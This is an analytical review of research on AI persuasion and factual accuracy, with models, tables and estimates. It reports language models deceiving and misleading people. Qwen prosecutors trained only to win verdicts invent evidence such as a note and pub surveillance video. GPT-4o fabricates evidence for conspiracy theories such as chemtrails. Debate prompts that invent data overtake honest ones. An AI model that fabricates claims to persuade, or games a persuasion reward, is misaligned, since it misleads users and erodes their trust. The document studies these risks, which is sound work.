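These results may conflict less than they seem to. Little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, so Zhao and colleagues may have picked an error that was unlikely to spread. An error in a persuasive conversation can spread more easily. If a chatbot invents a study and the listener asks about it, the chatbot may then invent its sample size, authors and main finding. Accuracy would also fall as such a conversation went on, so even a plot of accuracy by claim order couldn't fully separate exhaustion from errors that build on each other.

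Running out of usable claims is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the measured effect in biographies is small. Making a biography five times as long lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while the information prompt lowered the same version's accuracy by between 5 and 9. Persuasion may offer fewer usable claims, though nobody has measured how many, because a claim has to favour one side and, under the information prompt, be new to the listener.

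### What would raise the limit

If accuracy falls because a model runs out of true, relevant facts, then a model that knows more of them, or can look them up, should be able to make more claims before its accuracy falls. Zhao and colleagues suggest retrieval for this reason. Extra knowledge would help less if the cause is a tone that discourages hedging, or a prompt that rewards precise figures whether or not the model has them.

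Newer models may also be making more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model with the same persuasion prompt, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 study. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the older figure includes many small models, but it suggests that a current model may make many claims without much prompting.

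A model could also stop before it runs out of good claims. This requires it to recognise its weak claims, which models can do to some extent. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports large accuracy gains from removing claims with low confidence scores and rebuilding the answer from the rest. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) rated the reliability of each step in a model's reasoning and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to rely only on the reliable steps. The average factuality score of 1,000 answers rose from 68% to 80%. They then trained models to do this themselves. None of these tests involved persuasion.

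Training can also make a model produce too many claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) rewarded a model with 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one, minus a penalty of 0.6 per claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being true then adds $p - 0.6$ to the expected reward, so it raises the reward on average only if $p$ is above 0.6. Without the penalty, any claim with some chance of being true would raise the expected reward, and Liu and Wang warn that the model would produce many poor ones. A reward for persuasion alone could cause a worse version of this problem, because if false claims persuade at all, even a claim that is certainly false can raise the reward.

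The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion would be lost by leaving out the inaccurate claims. If each of the roughly 7 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations was worth 0.30 points, removing them all would reduce the 15.9-point effect by about 2 points. The loss would be smaller if later claims add less than earlier ones, and close to zero if the model could replace each inaccurate claim with an equally persuasive true one.

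## Whether false claims themselves persuade

Whether true claims can replace inaccurate ones without loss of persuasion depends partly on whether being false makes a claim more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) pointed out that, given their main results, inaccurate claims may have caused some of the extra persuasion or may have been a by-product of whatever did cause it, such as making more claims.

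### Adding, replacing and permitting

Suppose a chatbot argues for cycle lanes with ten true claims. If an experimenter adds an eleventh that cites an invented study, and people's opinions shift further, the invention persuaded them, but an eleventh true claim might have done the same. Only replacing one of the ten true claims with an invention isolates the effect of falsehood, because the number of claims stays the same. Telling the chatbot that it may lie doesn't isolate it, because the chatbot might add inventions, replace true claims with them, argue more boldly, or change nothing.

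Let $t$ be the average persuasive effect of a true claim and $f$ that of a false one. If the effects of claims simply add up, then changing the number of true claims by $\Delta T$ and of false claims by $\Delta F$ changes persuasion by

$$\Delta P = t\,\Delta T + f\,\Delta F + r$$

where $r$ covers anything else that changed, such as tone or length. With $r$ at zero, adding a false claim gives $f$, which is positive if false claims persuade at all. Replacing a true claim with a false one gives $f - t$, which is positive only if false claims persuade better. Permission to lie gives an unknown mixture, because the model's behaviour determines $\Delta T$, $\Delta F$ and $r$.

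False claims can therefore be both a "cause" and a "by-product." If $f$ equals $t$, each false claim contributed to persuasion, but a true one would have contributed just as much.

The result of a replacement test also depends on which falsehood the experimenter chooses. Changing "cut injuries by 41%" to "cut injuries by 44%" makes the claim false but hardly more impressive, so a listener who can't check it has little reason to react differently. Changing the figure to 90% would make the claim more impressive as well as false. A fair test has to use false claims that favor the argument as much as a real persuader's would.

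### Telling a model to fabricate

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B either the information prompt or a version that also told it to use fabricated information. The fabrication instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points (p = .006) but did not increase persuasion, which changed by an estimated −0.73 points (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28, p = .157). The researchers treated this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product.

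The result suggests that a campaign giving this instruction to this model would be unlikely to gain more than about 0.3 points. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of false claims in general, because the instruction barely changed how many the model made. Nearly a quarter of the model's claims in this experiment were inaccurate even without the instruction.

With the information prompt, conversations in this experiment averaged about nine claims across all models. Even at ten claims per conversation, 2.5 percentage points is only a quarter of a claim. Suppose false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, adding 0.60 points each instead of 0.30. Turning a quarter of a claim from true to false would then add

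$$0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075 \text{ points}$$

The analysis included about 3,600 people, but the same design would need about 1.3 million to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.075 points. If the effect were 0.28 points, the top of the interval, each false claim would have an advantage of about 1.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with false claims being more than four times as persuasive as true ones.

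The comparison may also have been slightly biased against fabrication. The researchers assigned about 2,900 people to this part of the experiment, so the 3,600 in the analysis probably include others who had received the information prompt with the same model. The reward model would have chosen the replies in about half of those extra conversations, and choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of the model being tested by about 2 points on average. The extra conversations would therefore raise the comparison group's average by perhaps half a point, enough to explain much of the apparent loss from fabricating.

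The test may be stronger than it looks, because the automated checker scored whether claims were accurate, and a model can invent a study whose finding happens to agree with real research. If the checker scored such inventions above 50, the instruction produced more fabrication than the 2.51 points suggest. Checking whether the cited studies exist would show how much more.

A much smaller experiment also found that allowing a model to fabricate made it little more persuasive. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in several formats. With a plain prompt, people moved an average of 0.78 points towards the model's side on a seven-point scale. When the prompt called for statistics and allowed the model to invent them, they moved 0.82. On a 0–100 scale, the difference is about 0.7 points, and the margin of error on each average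 is about 7.5.

Some of the fabricated statistics in that experiment were poorly chosen. One participant wanted companies to disclose more about their effect on the climate, and the model responded with statistics on what disclosure would cost the companies. In a more elaborate version, one copy of the model worked out how to appeal to the participant, another supplied statistics, and a third wrote the reply. This version moved people 1.15 points. Timm and colleagues suggest that fabricated statistics can be highly persuasive when they suit the listener. But this version also added personal information and private planning, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of fabricated and genuine statistics.

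When researchers change whether a model may lie, they often change other instructions too. In three of the four studies in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other study, the prompt removed that permission and also required truthful arguments.

### Holding the number of claims constant

Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to the replacement comparison with a regression. For every randomised condition in the 2025 study, they calculated the average attitude change $P$, the average number of claims $N$ and the average number of inaccurate claims $I$. They then fitted

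$$P = a + bN + cI$$

Here $b$ is the estimated effect of an accurate claim and $b + c$ is that of an inaccurate one, so $c$ is the estimated difference from replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one. They estimated these effects separately for four sets of conversations, because participants in the first experiment could have two conversations.

| Conversations | Accurate claim (points) | Inaccurate claim (points) | Difference, with 95% interval |
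|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 1.21 | −2.24 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| First experiment, second conversation | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Second experiment | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Third experiment | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

The difference is negative in all four sets, and in two it is too large to be chance. Taken literally, this would mean that true claims persuade better than false ones, and that false claims in the third experiment had almost no effect.

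The first row implies that each inaccurate claim lowered persuasion by more than 2 points, which is hard to believe. Those conversations included very small open models, and only 40% of the smallest one's claims were accurate. Such models are probably unpersuasive for many reasons, including clumsy writing and weak reasoning, and the regression attributes the effects of all of these to inaccurate claims. The third experiment may have a similar problem. If Grok-3, the least accurate model there, is less persuasive for some unrelated reason, false claims would look less persuasive than they are.

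The regression therefore doesn't support the idea that being false makes a claim more persuasive, but it can't rule out a modest advantage. Even if there were no confounding, the interval for the second experiment includes an advantage of up to 0.18 points per claim, just over a third of the value of an accurate claim.

A fairly small study could test this directly. Suppose researchers showed one group messages with 20 true claims each, and another group messages with 10 true claims and 10 invented ones. If each invented claim shifted opinion by 0.60 points and each true one by 0.30, the second group would move 3 points further. If opinions varied as much as in the fabrication test, a study of about 800 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

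The main obstacle to testing whether false claims themselves persuade is probably ethical, since researchers would have to misinform people deliberately. Timm and colleagues told their participants immediately afterwards that the facts in the debates were probably false. This limited the harm but also prevented them from measuring how long the effects lasted.

### What listeners notice

In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Consistent with this, their prediction of persuasion got worse when they counted only accurate claims. If inaccurate claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

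These results are still correlations, but the models in this study ranged from more accurate than the human persuaders to far less accurate, which makes it easier to separate the effects of accurate and inaccurate claims. The 2025 regression suggests that inaccurate claims are less persuasive than accurate ones, and the 2026 results suggest that they are about equally persuasive.

Participants' ratings suggest a reason. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If listeners can't tell which claims are true, they can only respond to how relevant, specific or plausible the claims seem, and true claims can have all of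 these qualities too.

The courtroom models that Wei and colleagues trained produced more obvious fabrications as training went on, but the listener was another language model, so this is weak evidence about how people respond.

People may do no better when they talk to the same unreliable model repeatedly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions with an assistant that argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

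When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. A persuader who makes false claims may therefore lose little credibility until somebody else corrects those claims. In politics, opponents and journalists sometimes correct false claims, but usually after a private conversation with a chatbot is over.

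### Arguing for a wrong answer

Earlier research had found that people are easier to persuade of something true, but Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence of this. Assistants did better when arguing for the correct answer only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times in a row raised participants' confidence in its next answer by 45.3 points on average, and by 46.1 when that answer was wrong. For an assistant with a mixed record, the figures were 29.9 and 23.3. Each average for wrong answers comes from fewer than 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

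The choice of questions probably made the wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers wanted questions on science, logic and probability that people found difficult, and in a trial run participants answered 47% of them correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. People who know little about a question have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Correct answers would presumably have a larger advantage on a familiar subject, such as whether the participants' own town has a hospital.

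This experiment varied the truth of the conclusion, which can differ from the truth of the claims that support it. In one conversation, a human adviser successfully argued for the correct answer using mistaken reasoning. The experiment therefore can't provide an estimate of $f - t$. But in the transcripts, advisers struggled to defend some of the wrong answers coherently.

### When true claims run out

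If false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, a persuader gains nothing from them as long as enough true claims are available. There are probably enough for many ordinary policy issues. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a persuasive chatbot made 12,681 claims about 60 issues, or about nine per conversation, and 95.7% of them scored above 50 for accuracy. In three-quarters of the conversations, every claim scored above 50. More than half of the claims that did not score above 50 scored exactly 50, so some of those may be borderline rather than wrong.

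Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across issues, and only five issues were below 90%. With about 200 claims per issue, chance alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 83.5%. Those five issues may have had fewer true claims to use, or evidence that was harder to check. Nine claims is also far fewer than the 37 that unlimited AI models averaged in the 2026 study, so these results don't show whether there would be enough true claims at that volume.

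The 2026 results allow a rough estimate of what a shortage would cost, since the gap between limited and unlimited AI works out at about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. Suppose that true and false claims are equally persuasive, and that a share $q$ of a persuader's claims are false. Dropping those claims without replacing them would then cost

$$2.6 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1-q} \text{ points}$$

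The loss is about 1.3 points if 30% of the claims are false and about 8.6 points if 90% are false, as they might be in a long defense of a flat Earth. The larger loss is more than half of the roughly 14 points that unlimited AI achieved on policy issues. The estimate is probably too high, because the limits also made the AI's replies shorter and slower. It also assumes that 37 claims for a flat Earth would be as persuasive as 37 claims for a tax policy.

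## What happens when persuasion is the only thing rewarded

Goodhart's law predicts that a model can become less accurate when developers reward it only for changing beliefs, even if false claims persuade people no better than true ones. Suppose a chatbot arguing for free school breakfasts drafts three replies. The first cites a real trial and the second cites a trial that never took place, and each moves the listener 4 points. The third admits that the evidence is mixed and moves the listener 1 point. Rewarding only belief change makes the first two replies more likely in future, by the same amount, and the third less likely. Accuracy falls because the invented trial was more persuasive than the admission, even though it was no more persuasive than the real trial.

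Fabricated evidence is also easier for a model to find by trial and error, because it can make up a plausible study on any topic but can cite a real one only if it has learned about it. Each round of training then makes the model a little more likely to fabricate, so the next round has more fabrications to reward.

On this account, rewarding only persuasion need not reduce accuracy. If listeners checked claims and stopped trusting a chatbot that made them up, the same reward would favour accuracy.

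### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to a goal. Whether any of them applies depends on the goal. A campaign that only wants to change minds is measuring exactly what it wants, and the false claims are mostly other people's problem. A developer who wants to persuade people with true claims has a measure that only partly matches the goal. Leaving aside tone and style, belief change $M$ is the change produced by true claims, $G$, plus the change produced by false ones, $X$:

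$$M = G + X$$

| Version | How the link breaks | Example in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for whatever separates it from the goal | The highest-scoring replies owe part of their score to false claims |
| Extremal | Hard selection reaches cases unlike those where the link held | Persuasive replies are usually accurate, but the most persuasive ones possible are not |
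| Causal | Someone changes a thing that accompanied the goal without causing it | Well-informed models cite more studies, so a developer demands citations and the model makes them up |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the measure | A model makes a claim it knows is false because the claim scores well |

The regressional version fits mild selection best. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where $G$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a bell curve. The share of any gain in $M$ that comes from $G$ is then

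$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose the persuasive effect of true claims varies between replies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that of false claims with a standard deviation of 1 point. Selecting replies for persuasion would increase both effects, with four-fifths of the gain coming from true claims and one-fifth from false ones.

The outcome can be worse if false claims occasionally have enormous effects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and shows that when extreme values of $X$ are much more common than extreme values of $G$, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, an invented confession might decide a murder trial, while real evidence is rarely as decisive. The highest-scoring arguments would then be those with a fake confession rather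 than the best real evidence.

The causal version describes the information prompt well, since the prompt required citations but gave the model nothing to cite. The extremal and adversarial versions matter more for reinforcement learning, which can take a model far from its original behaviour. The simplest form of the adversarial version also requires the model to know that its claims are false.

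### Choosing the best of 12 replies

Suppose a model drafts 12 replies and a reward model picks the one it predicts will be most persuasive. The drafts are 80% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Accuracy is only weakly related to the predicted score, with a correlation $\rho$ of −0.1. The highest of 12 scores from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected accuracy of the chosen reply is

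$$80 + \rho \times 15 \times 1.63 = 77.6\%$$

This selection lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, although the drafts themselves are no worse than before. The table shows the expected accuracy for other correlations and for a much larger number of drafts.

| Correlation between score and accuracy | Best of 12 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| −0.1 | 77.6% | 75.1% |
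| −0.3 | 72.7% | 65.4% |

These numbers are invented, but the loss at −0.1 is close to the 2.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured when a reward model chose replies for open models. A very weak link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy could therefore explain their result.

Choosing among drafts is a limited kind of optimisation because it can only pick replies that the original model would have written anyway. Gao and colleagues tested much stronger selection. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller models to imitate it, and used the imitations to choose among as many as 60,000 drafts. As selection became stronger, the chosen drafts' scores from the original reward model rose and then fell. Very strong selection using a persuasion reward model could therefore reduce persuasion as well as accuracy.

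### Training a prosecutor

Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes what the model writes. Wei and colleagues' experiment used Old Bailey trials from 1674 to 1913. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrication much easier to identify than in an open political debate.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two models from Alibaba. They trained on 1,121 cases and were tested on another 100. In each round, the prosecutor chose which evidence to present and wrote an argument of about 500 words. The juror was a larger Qwen model. A neutral juror started with a 0.5 probability of guilt, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and was told to demand overwhelming evidence.

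The researchers told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. The juror could not see the list of evidence, and was told that the prosecutor might leave things out but that whatever it revealed was "always true". The juror therefore had little reason to suspect that the prosecutor had invented evidence, and no way to check.

The table shows the results of training on the outcome-only reward with the stubborn juror.

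| | Before training | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per case | about 1 | more than 6 |

The trained models raised a sceptical juror's certainty from 10% to an average of 96%. They also used over 25% more kinds of misconduct per case, such as distorting evidence or misstating the burden of proof.

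In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its argument to the juror, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence, and surveillance video from a pub.

Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to persuade. After training against the stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B fabricated something in nearly every case, compared with 73% of cases after training against the neutral one. This fits the idea that models make things up when they run out of true claims, since a stubborn juror may demand more evidence than the prosecutor can find in the list.

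The same models also fabricated substantially more than before when they played a seller showing a house or a nutritionist giving advice, although neither task was part of the training. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabrications more than doubled.

The Qwen model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, this time with access to the evidence. It was told to count only specific, checkable inventions, such as a named witness or a document, and to leave out unjustified inferences. Computer science PhD students reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them. But those transcripts came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misconduct. None came from the models trained on belief change alone, so the figure of six fabrications per case is less certain than the fact that fabrication increased.

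### Which strategies moved the juror

A large rise in fabrication could mean that the juror responded only to misconduct. To test this, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials that the two models argued under a range of prompts, including some that told the model to use a single strategy. The auditing model recorded which of 42 strategies (31 legitimate and 11 illegitimate) each prosecutor used.

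The researchers then calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with the stubborn juror's final belief, after removing average differences between cases and between combinations of model and prompt. Without this adjustment, a strategy might look effective only because prosecutors used it in cases with strong evidence.

Misrepresentation, false information and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude, had some of the strongest positive correlations. But logical appeal and anchoring, which means giving the juror an early reference point, also ranked high. The reward therefore encouraged both good reasoning and fabrication, without favoring either.

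These correlations don't show that false information caused the larger shifts, since a prosecutor who invents a witness may also argue more forcefully overall. Even if false information did cause them, the juror's instructions gave invented evidence an advantage it wouldn't usually have. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in people.

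### Did the models know their claims were false?

Wei and colleagues distinguish deception, where a model recognises that the evidence does not support its claim, from hallucination, where it fails to recognise this. They collected fabricated claims that the models had made before training, halfway through and at the end. They asked the models from all three stages whether each claim was true of the case.

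The model was asked the same question in two ways. In the direct version, it saw only the case background, the evidence and the claim. In the other, it saw the trial up to just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with the question and required a truthful answer.

Fabrications produced late in training were easier for any given version of a model to recognise as false than those produced early. But later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. These changes have opposite effects on the share of fabrications that were deliberate, so that share could have risen or fallen.

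The models also made more errors when the judge questioned them during the trial. The researchers interpret this as hallucination under pressure, but a model trained to win over a judge may instead keep lying when the judge asks a question, even if it would answer correctly elsewhere. Another weakness is that the test counted only false claims that the model accepted as true, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would seem to have become worse at recognising fabrications.

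Still, the direct version suggests that part of the problem is hallucination, since the model had the evidence and no juror to persuade. If so, telling a model to be honest can't prevent every fabrication, because it may follow the instruction as well as it can and still present something it made up as fact.

### Customers, voters and social media users

El and Zou found a similar pattern when models competed for an audience, but with much smaller effects. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the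 simulated people thought of each version.

The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. GPT-4o then compared their texts with these sources. The table gives some of the results for the second method.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
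| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract reports a 188.6% relative increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra sales pitches. The disinformation test also counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation, so it would flag a correct figure the model remembered from elsewhere.

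These low rates suggest that most of the gain in popularity came from something other than the extra falsehoods. If the false claim in each additional misleading sales pitch had raised its win rate from half to 100%, Llama's overall win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the falsehoods, they were mainly a by-product of training.

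Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming both more popular and less likely to contain unsupported figures. The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models gained at least as much popularity on average. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, so success did not require a fixed amount of inaccuracy.

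### Would people reward the same behaviour?

Simulated listeners are practical to use in training, but they may reward things that people would not. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) also trained a small model against a simulated listener. They based their setup on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the persuader commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and the listener interprets the result rationally. The persuader can't lie but can choose how much to disclose.

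In this theory, a persuader can raise the listener's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others, so it can't raise the average. If a tenth of the defendants were guilty, as the stubborn juror assumed, a rational juror would still put the probability of guilt at 10% on average after hearing the prosecution. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment reached 59% with the untrained Qwen3-4B and 96% with the trained one. Either far more than a tenth of the defendants were guilty or the juror was much too easy to persuade, and the invented surveillance video suggests that gullibility was at least part of the reason.

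Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts in which one model tried to persuade another, and found that the listener's beliefs generally moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This somewhat supports using simulated listeners. But a listener can react sensibly in ordinary conversations and still have weaknesses that a persuader discovers only through training. For example, one trained prosecutor told the juror that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%". This may work better on a language model that has to state a probability than on a person.

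Some evidence suggests that gains made with simulated listeners transfer to people. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and the people chose the trained version's pitch 56.2% of the time. This almost matches the simulated result, but it doesn't show that people liked the false claims in the pitches.

The researchers suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. That is plausible for claims people can easily check, such as whether a phone case is made of silicone. Outside knowledge would probably help less with obscure statistics, since people in political conversations barely noticed which claims were inaccurate.

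The best evidence from human listeners comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained a reward model on real opinion changes. Using it to choose among drafts lowered the open models' accuracy by only about two points. This effect is far milder than the Old Bailey result, but that experiment differed in method as well as listeners, because it used reinforcement learning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a model with reinforcement learning on real people's belief changes and count its false claims before and after.

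### Persuading against an opponent

Optimising for persuasion may do less harm when somebody can challenge the persuader. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), two copies of a model read a text and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge model that had not read the text picked the answer it found more convincing. The researchers optimised the debaters' instructions rather than the models themselves. In each of 20 rounds, they ran a tournament, kept the more successful half of the instructions and had a model write new variants.

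The debaters' instructions were optimised to win debates, with no reward for the truth, and debaters using each set had to argue for both correct and incorrect answers. Even so, the judge became more accurate on new questions as the debaters became more persuasive. On these questions, the judge was often at least as accurate with instructions optimised for persuasion as with instructions optimised to help it find the correct answer.

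Accuracy here means that the judge chose the correct answer, not that the debaters' claims were true. In a run with ten questions, the correlation between success in debates and the judge's accuracy was 0.89, but the data included a group of deliberately bad instructions kept for comparison, which probably made the correlation stronger. In another run, deceptive instructions descended from prompts such as "You invent data" overtook rational ones in the last two rounds. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone.

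Having an opponent in the debate may explain why the judge did not suffer. Both debaters had read the text, so each could point out anything the other made up, and being caught might lose the debate. The Old Bailey prosecutor faced no defence lawyer, and a chatbot talking privately with a voter usually has no opponent either.

### Putting a price on false claims

An opponent makes false claims costly, and a developer can do the same through the reward. Let $P$ be the change in belief, $F$ the number of false claims and $\lambda$ a penalty for each one:

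$$R = P - \lambda F$$

As before, $t$ is the average persuasive effect of a true claim and $f$ that of a false one. Adding a false claim raises the reward if $f > \lambda$, and replacing a true claim with a false one raises it if $f - t > \lambda$. An outcome-only reward sets $\lambda$ to zero.

If true and false claims are about equally persuasive, even a small penalty on false claims is enough to favor replacing them with true ones, provided that the model can find them. Once the model runs out of true claims, it takes a larger penalty to stop it from adding false ones. That penalty would have to exceed the points each claim adds, which was about 0.30 in the 2025 study.

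The Goodhart account therefore predicts that accuracy will tend to erode when training doesn't penalize false claims, but developers can penalize them. The outcome-only experiments don't show how much less persuasive this would make the model, which Wei and colleagues measured separately by adding penalties for misconduct.

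## Telling models to persuade only with true claims

Developers can also discourage false claims without any training by using an accuracy instruction, a prompt that tells the model to persuade only with true claims and sound arguments. The best evidence on how this affects persuasion comes from Costello and colleagues, who tested it on conspiracy theories. With this instruction, GPT-4o lost most of its persuasive effect when arguing for a conspiracy theory, but little or none when arguing against one.

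### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, so the model could either raise or lower their confidence. They randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five or six minutes, then asked for a new rating. They also checked the theories and found that 91% were false and only 2% were true, so a model arguing against one was nearly always arguing for the truth.

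In the first two studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. Study 3 also used the standard version, but the researchers removed that permission and told the model it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade.

| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard model | Study 3: accuracy instruction |
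|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief, arguing for the theory (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Fall in belief, arguing against it (points) | 12.1 | 12.9 | 10.98 |
| False claims, arguing for the theory | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, arguing against it | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims. This participant's confidence fell to 10%. On average, the corrections in Study 2 lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly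 below its original level.

The accuracy instruction reduced the model's effect by 62% when it argued for a theory and by 15% when it argued against one. The 15% reduction could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out a real one. The published intervals imply that when the model argued against a theory, the instruction could have reduced its effect by up to 5 points or increased it by about 1 point. They also imply that the reduction was between 1.4 and 9.5 points larger when the model argued for a theory, so the difference between the two sides is unlikely to be due to chance.

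The instruction also had little to correct when the model argued against a theory, because only 4.5% of those claims were false without it. Study 3 therefore provides little evidence on whether an inaccurate persuader could become accurate without becoming less persuasive, even when arguing for the true side. Study 1 is more informative because, when arguing against a theory, the model without safeguards made false claims more than twice as often as the standard model but was no more persuasive.

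### Where the lost persuasion went

The model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to do so under the accuracy instruction. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Participants' belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which lowered the average for the whole group.

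In the other 85%, the model kept 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, or about 7.6 points. So of the 7.4 points it lost overall, about 4 came from less persuasive arguments and about 3 from conversations in which it didn't argue its side. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss "largely" to the model's failure to argue its side, but by this calculation that explains less than half of it. The split is approximate because the theories the model didn't argue for were probably those with the least evidence, and truthful arguments for them would presumably have been less persuasive than the ones it made.

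It is harder to explain why the truthful arguments persuaded people less. The model made almost as many checkable claims about the theory as before, 12.0 per conversation instead of 12.6, but these averages combine both sides, so the drop could be larger on one of them. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, each doubling of the number of claims was worth about 2.6 points. At that rate, even if the model had dropped every false claim (23% of the total) and replaced none, it would have lost only about 1 point, not 4.

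One explanation is that the false claims were more persuasive than the true ones. A leaked memo in which officials plan a cover-up is much stronger evidence than a true statement that the same officials once lied about something else. If the conspiracy theory is false, the memo probably doesn't exist, so the model has to invent it. In policy conversations, however, false claims seem to be about as persuasive as true ones, perhaps because a true claim of similar strength is usually available.

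The instruction may also have changed the model's tone. A model told to use only true claims might mention that investigators found no evidence for the theory, or say that something "raises questions" rather than that it proves a plot. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a model write confident and hedged versions of the same truthful case and comparing how well each persuades.

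### Comparing separate studies

The researchers randomly assigned people to hear arguments for or against a theory, but they didn't randomly assign the accuracy instruction. They recruited a new sample for Study 3 and compared its results with those of Study 2. The average age was 48 in Study 3 and 59 in Study 2, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

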